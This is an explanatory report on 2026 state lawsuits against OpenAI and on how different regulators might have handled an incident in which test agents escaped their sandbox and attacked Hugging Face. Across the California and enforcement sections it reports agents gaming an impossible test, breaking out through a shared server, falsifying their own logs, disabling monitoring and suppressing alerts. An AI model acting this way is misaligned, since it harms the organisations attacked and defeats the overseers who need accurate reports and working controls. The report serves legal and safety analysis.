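As WPTV describes it, the request does not specify which outsiders would approve a model or what standard they would apply. A judge could easily check whether OpenAI had a signed approval, so the order would be easier to enforce than one that only required adequate safeguards. But the approver would then make the engineering decision.

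If OpenAI chose the approver, it could pick a lenient one. The judge could instead appoint an expert or let both sides choose, as Meta and the states will do for their auditor. The approver would have a power much like an inspectorate's, but without the published procedures and appeal tribunal that constrain HSE. California's planned system for designating expert auditors could eventually supply candidates.

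Altman may have suggested a standard himself. On 23 September he told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans will keep it under control, and Uthmeier quotes this in the motion. This standard resembles the safety case that HSE requires from offshore operators, but HSE has specialists who can judge how strong a case is.

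The judge would also have to define what counts as a new model, because OpenAI keeps adjusting its existing models. A ban that covered every adjustment could prevent the company from correcting a dangerous fault, while a ban only on training from scratch would let it turn an old model into a much more capable one.

### One county's court and the rest of the country

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but Florida argues that its court has authority over the company because ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including thousands in Highlands County. Those users are a sound basis for orders about how ChatGPT treats Floridians. A court with authority over a company can sometimes order it to act elsewhere too, but a model that nobody in Florida has used has a much weaker connection to the state. In the list in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions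 on OpenAI*, the orders on minors and children's data apply only in Florida, while the order on development has no such limit.

The US Constitution restricts how far one state can regulate business in another, although lawyers dispute how far that is. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Florida could use that ruling to defend a rule against offering an unapproved model to Floridians, but a ban on training the model in another state would go further by regulating conduct outside Florida.

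The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), an opinion article in a conservative outlet, reads the motion as a limit on releases in Florida. Such a limit would be easier to defend, but it would not cover models still in testing, like the agents in the July attack.

In November 2026 an Indiana judge, Patrick Dietrick, dismissed a suit by the state's attorney general against a group of pornography sites. The attorney general had sued because people in Indiana could get past the sites' blocks by disguising their location. Dietrick wrote that Indiana had no comparable interest in making adults elsewhere submit to its age checks, as Biometric Update's *Mississippi age checks survive court challenge as Indiana hits VPN limits* reports. The ruling does not bind Florida's courts, and it relied partly on the right to free speech, which may matter less for training a model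 than for publishing a website. Florida can also argue, as Indiana could not, that an agent that escapes from a computer in another state could attack a hospital in Miami.

### The eight suits of 14 October

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and large passages of the complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). All eight accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They also allege that the company created a public nuisance, as Stanciuc notes in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (2026).

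The complaints differ in what they add. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so the court could rule on that testing even if it rejected the chatbot claims. Montana adds claims under its privacy law. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which would be much harder to prove than a false statement to parents.

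The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves, unless it can give assurances about them. A court would struggle to say which models this covers. The restriction could cover only systems that redesign themselves with no human involved, or any model that helps engineers write the software for its successor, which is already ordinary work at AI companies.

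Arkansas goes further and asks its court to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. This is hard to reconcile with Florida's motion, because Florida's independent approvers would need test results to judge a new model. Developers also often need to test a model to know whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI could probably satisfy both states only if the Arkansas court allowed testing in a sealed environment.

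Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that the group is far smaller than the 42 that joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. The Republicans are not following President Trump, who, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of separate state rules.

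Governor Ron DeSantis, who has campaigned against the power of technology companies, appointed his former chief of staff, Uthmeier, as attorney general in 2025. Uthmeier's 2026 campaign for a full term highlighted his cases against those companies. A bill on chatbots containing DeSantis's proposed AI protections for consumers and children passed the Florida Senate but died in the House, whose Speaker preferred to leave AI to the federal government. Uthmeier is now asking a judge to restrict AI development.

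### How many enforcers are examining OpenAI

Ten states had sued OpenAI by early December: Florida, the eight that sued in October, and California, which in November accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued.

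Other enforcers are still gathering information. EWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* describes a demand for information from New York's attorney general, Letitia James, on behalf of a large coalition. CNA carried a Reuters report on two more inquiries, one led by Iowa and one by the Federal Trade Commission.

| Enforcer | Action in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
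| Florida | Criminal inquiry (April), civil suit (June) | University shooting, ChatGPT's safety, rogue agents |
| New York, for a reported 42 states | Subpoena (June) | Advertising, user engagement, personal data, minors and older people |
| Iowa, for 15 states | Request for information (reported 1 October) | Hugging Face attack |
| Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry into several AI companies (reported 30 September) | Dangers to consumers |
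| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Separate suits (October) | ChatGPT's safety, children's data, rogue agents |
| California | Subpoena (reported 1 October), civil suit (November) | Cybersecurity, safety claims |

These enforcers share many concerns, and their questions overlap. Iowa and Arkansas both joined the request about Hugging Face and sued two weeks after Reuters reported the request. OpenAI will have to produce many of the same documents several times.

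The enforcers are less consistent about remedies. The October complaints are similar because the states used the same lawyers, but the eight judges may still interpret them differently. OpenAI could apply different warnings and age limits in each state, but it trains one model for the whole country. The strictest order on training would therefore apply nationwide in practice, even if every other court had refused to grant one.

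### Rules for one company or for the industry

OpenAI responded to both Florida and the eight states by saying it wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". On 9 September it had called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported. This is a fair objection to the injunction, because a court that stopped only OpenAI would leave its rivals free to take the same risks. Anthropic, for example, has also been investigating cases in which its agents broke into other organisations' systems. But a company cannot excuse a breach of existing law by pointing to its competitors, and national rules might replace stricter state ones.

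Attorneys general have begun to sue other developers over different harms. Virginia and Oregon sued xAI in late November over sexual images made by its chatbot, Grok, and New Mexico followed on 1 December, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). None of the three suits, as described there, would restrict the development of new models.

Several attorneys general agree that Congress should have acted, but their conclusion differs from OpenAI's. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait, because members of Congress had introduced over 150 bills and most had not had a committee vote (HPPR, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*, 2026). Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, who helps lead a bipartisan task force on AI, had made the same complaint in 2025. That December, 42 attorneys general sent a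 letter demanding that 13 technology companies test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings, according to Law360. The letter treated the companies more evenly than a lawsuit against one of them would, but it cannot compel them to comply.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry comes closest to what OpenAI says it wants, since it covers Anthropic and other developers too. If the inquiry led to consent orders with similar terms, the main developers could face common rules without a new Act of Congress. But the Commission would have to persuade each company to agree, or bring a case against it.

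## California against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it tests models before customers can use them. Florida and the eight states that sued in October complain mostly about ChatGPT's effect on its users. California's case is closer to a workplace inspection, because Bonta is asking a court to decide whether OpenAI took adequate precautions inside its own laboratory.

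### From the attack to the lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their ability accurately. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

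Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 then took part in the attack, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

Politico reported Bonta's investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays that report, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He served an investigative subpoena around September 29 or 30. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) explains that the subpoena covered the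 Hugging Face attack as well as other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models.

The attorney general sued less than seven weeks later, in San Francisco Superior Court. He repeated his accusations in his newsletter later that week, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court had apparently made no substantive ruling by early December, so the state's account of what OpenAI knew and did is still an allegation.

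### The unfair competition claim

In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta sues the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. His first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can win by proving any one of the three.

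To show that OpenAI's statements were "fraudulent", the state only has to prove that they were likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. But he says it broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out.

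The state has some good evidence for this. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But the result will depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's earlier promises. A court can check a promise of constant monitoring against what the company did, but a statement that it takes safety seriously is too vague to be proved false.

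OpenAI might argue that the First Amendment protects what it says about its research, but a California precedent makes that argument difficult. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the state's Supreme Court treated Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, which the law can punish if it misleads. A company's description of its own test safeguards seems similar.

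An "unfair" practice is harder to define, and California's courts have used several tests. Some courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Others ask whether the practice conflicts with a policy the legislature has written into law. Bonta would probably prefer the first test, because no California statute sets a standard for test environments.

To prove an "unlawful" practice, the state has to show that OpenAI broke some other law. The laws against hacking are the obvious candidates. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety, told KQED that people would probably treat the same intrusion by a foreign state as a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But these laws generally punish someone who breaks in knowingly, and OpenAI maintains that no human directed the agents. The state would have to show that a company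 can knowingly break in through software it told to hack something else.

### The public nuisance claim

The second claim is public nuisance, on which New Mexico won against Meta in August. Under California law, the state must prove that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference that affected a whole community or a considerable number of people. The court decides whether the interference was unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct.

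California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This argument assumes that the testing was unsafe, which is the point in dispute. Testing whether a model can hack is valuable, and SB 53 itself requires large developers to assess such risks. Switching off a model's filters for these tests also makes sense, because otherwise a developer might learn only that the model refuses. The question is whether OpenAI should have contained and watched the agents better while the filters were off.

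HSE's inspectors weigh risk against precaution much as a Californian judge does in a nuisance case, but their test of gross disproportion is weighted more heavily towards safety. In the nuisance case, the state also has the burden of proof.

The state's other difficulty is that the attack hit one company and ended after about two and a half days. Bonta answers that the nuisance is OpenAI's continuing practice of testing dangerous models without adequate controls, and that this practice threatens anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. He mentions power grids, hospitals and banks. This argument could satisfy the requirement that a public nuisance affect a considerable number of people, but it relies on harm that has not happened, so the state will have to persuade the judge that the threat is real.

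In the best-known Californian precedent, an appeals court in 2017 largely upheld an order that made three companies pay into a fund to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. Knowledge of the danger may matter just as much in the case against OpenAI, and Bonta alleges that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The paint case also suggests that such cases can be slow, since it began in 2000 and ended with a $305m settlement in 2019.

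### Why the caption leaves out SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but NPR, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times do not mention SB 53 in their accounts of the suit, which suggests it plays a small part at most. Bonta does not appear to have explained the omission.

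One possible reason is that SB 53's reporting duty does not clearly cover the attack. KQED reported in July that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about it, since nobody was hurt, there was no catastrophic damage, and the act excludes the kind of test the company was running. That exclusion may not apply, because it covers deception by a model only in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Even without the exclusion, the state would have to show that the incident revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the act defines narrowly.

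A later disclosure may fit SB 53 better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent did this by deception during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply.

Bonta could also have accused OpenAI of failing to follow its published safety framework, which is itself a violation of SB 53. His allegation that the company broke its "own internal policies" is not necessarily the same charge, because those policies may contain promises that the published framework does not.

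California's attorney general has brought his most important AI safety case under statutes that do not mention AI and are much older than SB 53, the country's first frontier AI law. The older laws have two further advantages for him. The Unfair Competition Law expressly lets a court grant an injunction, while SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. SB 53 also excuses some misleading statements made in good faith, but an honest mistake can still violate the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive.

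### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. NPR reports a further accusation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

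OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He has also pointed to a detailed technical report, an independent report that OpenAI commissioned and published, and the notices it sent to affected organisations (The Vanguard, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

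Both accounts could be true, because a company can brief officials often and still keep back its logs and internal messages. A subpoena lets the state choose the subject, which the company does in a briefing. An investigator also needs the records behind a published report to check whether it leaves anything out.

Some of the redactions may be justified. Messages to organisations that the agents entered could describe weaknesses that those organisations have not yet fixed. OpenAI also had little time, since a typical demand allows about 30 days for a reply and Bonta sued within seven weeks. (He refers to "subpoenas" in the plural, so he may have served an earlier one.)

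Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, as he did against two plastics industry groups in 2024. Suing instead entitles him to discovery, in which each side can require the other to hand over evidence and answer questions under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may not see much of it if the parties settle before trial.

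Discovery will be most useful if the evidence still exists in its original form. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its research systems, so the environment the agents escaped from may no longer exist. Fifteen other states have demanded that the company preserve its records of the attack.

### What "over 80" losses of control means

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have discovered. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, puts the number publicly disclosed at 28, but the larger outlets do not give that figure.

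The state's descriptions of the 80 incidents vary. Its complaint refers to "over 80" losses of control, its press release to "at least 80", and Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

The danger is hard to judge from the number alone. An agent that opens a website it was told to avoid might count as a loss of control, and so might one that breaks into a hospital. The number of tests OpenAI ran also matters, since 80 failures in a thousand tests would be far more worrying than 80 in ten million. OpenAI presumably knows what happened in each case and how many tests it ran, which is one reason the state wants its records.

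Bonta alleges that in some of the other incidents, agents got into code databases, informational websites and government systems. These included Australian sites, from which the agents took non-public data in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. He also alleges that a swarm of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Pusateri says the company has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

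### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's main public argument is that the state has singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This is partly true. Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Bonta's office says it is monitoring the rest of the industry, but it has brought this case only against OpenAI.

The argument may help OpenAI more in public than in court. If every major laboratory had already identified the problem, that supports Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI would do better to show that its precautions were as good as anyone's and that nobody knew how to do more at the time.

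OpenAI could also argue that it has fixed the problem. A California court can refuse an injunction if the defendant has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to repeat it. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and more money for stopping misaligned behaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state can reply by citing what OpenAI has published since, including the October report on disabled monitoring and research a month later which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

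These improvements pose problems for both sides as evidence. After a trainer's death, SeaWorld put up barriers, which OSHA then used to show that barriers were feasible. California courts do not let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove negligence, but may admit them for other purposes, such as showing that a better precaution was possible.

The suit is some evidence that Bonta can resist pressure from industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies brought $366bn of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An official who cared mainly about the budget would have had a strong reason not to sue OpenAI. But Bonta also had a reason to sue, because a year earlier he had let OpenAI restructure in return for promises about safety.

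### Penalties, profits and the injunction

The state asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

The actual figure could be much lower or much higher. The state has to prove each violation at trial, and some of the 80 incidents may have been harmless. The nonprofit could argue that it ran no tests, and if the court agreed, the total would be halved. The $2,500 is also a maximum, and the judge must consider factors such as how serious and deliberate the violations were and how much money the defendant has.

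The law does not define a violation, so the judge could count something other than incidents. If the violation is a misleading statement about safety, the judge might count every document that contained it or every customer it reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but had counted each piece of misleading material separately, for a total of roughly 240,000 violations. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation, a million misled customers would mean a penalty of $2.5bn for each defendant.

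The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. This could cost OpenAI far more than $400,000, but the state would have to connect the profits to the misconduct, and an experimental model earns nothing in a test. The state might argue that OpenAI saved money on monitoring, released models sooner because it tested them carelessly, or won customers with false assurances. The saving on monitoring would be the easiest of these gains to calculate and probably the smallest.

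The injunction would matter most, since it could change how OpenAI tests every future model. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure its test environments. These demands are narrower than Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval, and a judge may find them easier to grant. The court's authority is also clearer, because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco.

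But an order to make the environment "secure" would be too vague to enforce, like the Federal Trade Commission's order against LabMD. OpenAI presumably thought its environment was secure in July. The state would need to specify precautions that someone can check, such as how quickly a person must respond to an alert or who must approve a test with the filters off. The order would also need to include a way to update them.

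### Who would decide whether the safeguards were adequate

A single judge would probably make that decision. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that a defendant has no right to a jury when the government sues under the Unfair Competition Law, even for civil penalties. Judges also normally decide whether to order an end to a public nuisance. Unlike a jury, which gives only a verdict, a judge would at least give the losing side written reasons, which other developers' lawyers could study.

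The judge could settle part of the case with little engineering knowledge, by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did. The nuisance claim is harder, because to find the testing unreasonable the judge would have to know what a careful developer would have done in July 2026, and no published standard covers that. Each side would call experts, but many of the people who know most about containing AI agents work for OpenAI or its competitors, so the state may struggle to find someone who is both well informed and independent.

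OpenAI's own staff may be the state's best witnesses. Their views on what the company should have monitored are more useful than an outsider's because they knew the system and wrote before any lawsuit. Bonta has asked people with information to come forward, and he quotes current and former employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. But that warning is about the future of AI development and does not show that a particular safeguard was inadequate.

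California law also allows a judge to appoint a neutral expert, who in this case could inspect the test environment, if OpenAI has kept it, and advise on the wording of an injunction. The state would still need its own people to decide what to ask the court for. It is not publicly known whether any of the technologists Bonta planned to hire worked on this case, or whether any has ever run a test like OpenAI's.

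## The Hugging Face attack under each kind of enforcer

California responded to OpenAI's July attack with a lawsuit. An inspectorate would have used other tools, such as notices, citations and recalls. The attack and OpenAI's response to it are real, but no AI inspectorate existed in 2026, so the inspectorate actions described below are hypothetical.

### The real clock

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July 2026. Outside investigators published their findings 44 days later, on 26 August, and California sued on 16 November, 126 days after the attack ended. By early December, apparently no court had ordered OpenAI to change how it tests models.

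The delay is longer if counted from when the hazard arose. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the agents' first escape to 26 May, 174 days before the suit. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a shared server meant to let them download software without going online.

OpenAI acted faster than any enforcer once it understood what had happened. It linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and stopped the test that day. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

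### What METR saw, and by whose permission

The outside investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the roughly 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

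This access let them work out why the agents attacked. The test required each agent to break into a program through one particular weakness, but this was accidentally impossible for many of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and to a lesser extent to steal the answers. Over 90% of the agents already active on the shared message board quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

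The researchers also found that agents had learned to falsify their own logs. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show a false command or result. These were small trials, and METR saw no sign of anything larger but could not rule it out. An attorney general who relied on such logs would need someone who could check them.

If the California Department of Justice is right about how OpenAI answered its subpoenas, California got much less than METR did. But METR's request was narrower, and OpenAI had agreed to it.

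That agreement also limited what METR could examine. OpenAI chose the period to be reviewed, which left out the agents' escapes in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, which is close to what a Californian judge will have to decide. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR could not run the main model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and locked it away.

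The third visit depended on OpenAI's goodwill. During the second visit, METR traced a sample of messages and concluded that its transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the check, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the researchers back to study a nearly complete set. They discovered the falsified records on that visit. Without the invitation, METR could have published a warning about the missing transcripts but could not have obtained them.

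METR also admits it was conscious that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

It is harder to say what compelled access would have revealed. An inspector could have required OpenAI to hand over the records that METR's terms excluded and to run the model in isolation. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. But OpenAI's researchers were forthcoming with invited guests, and they might say less to an official who could use their answers against their employer.

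An inspectorate would also face the same volume of evidence. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do much of the analysis. The model made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for this work. An independent inspectorate would need its own computing budget and preferably a model from a different developer.

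### A prohibition notice with the wrong trigger

Suppose California had an AI inspectorate with the powers of Britain's HSE and staff who could test models. Suppose also that it learned of OpenAI's role when the public did, on 21 July. An inspector could have arrived the next day, nine days after the attack ended.

The inspector's first problem would have been preserving evidence. A British inspector can order a company to leave part of a site undisturbed, but OpenAI was wiping compromised machines and rebuilding the systems around them. Leaving those machines alone might have let agents back in. The inspector would have had to ask for exact copies of the machines before letting the work continue.

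The prohibition notice would probably have failed under the wording of British law, because the inspector must believe that the activity risks serious personal injury. The agents took credentials, code and data, but nobody was hurt. The inspector could argue that agents able to enter Hugging Face could also enter a hospital. METR found that the agents chose Hugging Face because they expected to find clues about the test there, and a hospital would have had none. But METR also found that they broke into an unrelated customer's system on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack, so nobody can be sure that breaking into the next such system would be harmless.

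A better trigger for AI would also cover the risk that an AI system will enter a computer system without its owner's permission and run code or take non-public data there. The inspector could act before an intrusion, because the notice would still require only a risk. The permission condition would exempt the programs that OpenAI gave its agents to attack, but not OpenAI's own server, which agents had taken over in June. The 

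condition about code and data would stop an inspector from closing a laboratory just because an agent had opened a forbidden web page. Some of the 80 or more losses of control that California describes may be no worse than that.

With this wording, the inspector could have forbidden OpenAI to run hacking tests with the filters off while the agents could reach any shared server. OpenAI might have appealed, arguing that it had already disabled the test on 20 July. Under the Chevron ruling, a tribunal would assess the risk as it stood on the day of the notice, using everything learned since. A notice can cover an activity that is likely to start, so the appeal would probably depend on whether OpenAI meant to resume such tests soon.

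### The guess inside the Enforcement Management Model

The inspector would first deal with any immediate danger, then use HSE's Enforcement Management Model to choose between a letter, an improvement notice and a prosecution. The inspector would have at least two priorities for action: agents could get out through the shared server, and staff had let a test continue after an alert.

The inspector would then rate the actual risk. HSE's scale measures injuries, so the inspector would have to judge what injury an intrusion could cause. Suppose the inspector decides that an escaped agent could disrupt a hospital, and rates a serious injury as possible.

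Next comes the benchmark, the risk that would remain if OpenAI had done everything the law required. Nobody has set one for hacking tests. If the inspector guesses that a serious injury should be a remote possibility, the gap is moderate. If the inspector guesses that it should be negligible, the gap is extreme. (Both results follow HSE's treatment of the cherry pickers, using its table for accidents that hurt one person or a few.)

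No regulator has published a standard for containing AI agents, so the standard would be interpretative. OpenAI would then receive a letter of advice if the inspector guessed that the gap was moderate, or an improvement notice, which is an order, if they guessed it was extreme.

An inspector's strongest case concerns OpenAI's shared login details. Many of its tests used the same ones for Artifactory, and giving each user no more access than necessary is an old rule of computer security. An inspector could reasonably call that rule an established standard, and could consider prosecution if the gap was extreme. But OpenAI had already withdrawn the shared login from new tests by 6 July, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a different flaw, which nobody had known about.

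OpenAI has since written its own rule for serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspectorate that followed HSE's practice would have to evaluate this rule before holding other developers to it.

### An OSHA-style citation

The American general duty clause protects only employees, so OSHA could not have used it in response to the Hugging Face attack unless a legislature had extended it to the public and to computer intrusions.

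The agency could define the hazard as running hacking tests, with the filters off, on machines connected to a server that could reach the internet. It would use OpenAI's records to prove that the company recognised the hazard, as OSHA did with SeaWorld's. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same kind of test. OpenAI could reply that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the messages meant.

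It would be easier to prove that a feasible precaution existed. OpenAI states that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company would find it awkward to argue later that such monitoring was impractical. A careful judge would still want someone to test whether the alert would have come that early, because OpenAI made the claim in hindsight.

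If OpenAI contested the citation, a first decision could take about two years, as in SeaWorld's case, and OpenAI would usually not have to correct the hazard in the meantime. A company facing suits from ten states would have a strong reason to contest, since each state could use an admitted violation in its suit. By the time of a final order, OpenAI would probably have replaced both the models and the test.

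### A recall with nothing to call back

An NHTSA-style recall suits a model that people are using. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so that model had no customers to warn or to report failures.

The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. But OpenAI had switched off the model's filters for the test, and METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A regulator that wanted to recall the public version would have to find a defect in that version, but the most obvious fault in July was in the test environment, which OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

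Recall powers could still help in one way. A regulator could use them to require a developer to trace and report any models derived from a faulty one or trained on its output, much as a carmaker has to trace a bad batch of airbags. This matters because an unreleased model can pass its behavior to released ones, for example by producing the text they learn from. The terms METR worked under did not let it investigate whether this might have happened here. OpenAI says it stopped work on models derived from the one in the attack.

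### The four enforcers side by side

For the inspectorate, the table assumes a trigger that covers intrusions. For the citation, it assumes a duty that protects the public.

| | State attorney general (real case) | British-style inspectorate | OSHA-style agency | NHTSA-style agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest binding order | None by early December | 22 July | 15 working days after the citation if OpenAI accepts it; perhaps two years if not | None for the unreleased model; for a released one, whenever the developer files a recall (851 days in the Autopilot case) |
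| Who judges the engineering | A judge, after hearing both sides' experts | An inspector, then a tribunal | Agency staff, then an administrative law judge | Agency engineers, then a federal court if the developer refuses |
| What the enforcer must show | Statements likely to deceive, or an unreasonable danger to the community | A risk of injury or intrusion on the day of the notice | A recognised hazard and a feasible precaution | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety |
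| Effect of an appeal | Usually suspends an order to take new steps, but not an order to stop | The notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it | A contest suspends the duty to correct | A court case can delay the remedy, but the agency can require a provisional warning |
| Main outside pressure | Elections and donors | Ministers who choose the board and set the budget | Staff cuts and empty seats on the review commission | Staff cuts and a company's friends in the White House |

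If Bonta asked for an order to build a monitoring system, OpenAI could usually suspend it by appealing, because it requires new steps (see the entry on Californian appeals). An order not to run hacking tests without monitoring would be more likely to stay in force during an appeal, because it is closer to a plain prohibition.

The inspectorate's date is by far the earliest, but an order on 22 July would have come after the harm. Two objections suggest the order would have achieved little.

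### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI stopped the dangerous work without an order. After the attack it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In August OpenAI said it was keeping its largest planned run on hold for longer. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

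These pauses went further than a narrow prohibition notice would have, since they also affected models that had no part in the attack. The objection is therefore largely right about late July, when an inspector's notice would mostly have forbidden what OpenAI had already stopped.

OpenAI paused readily after a public disaster, but not after the private warnings in the weeks before it. On 27 June its on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. It rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again.

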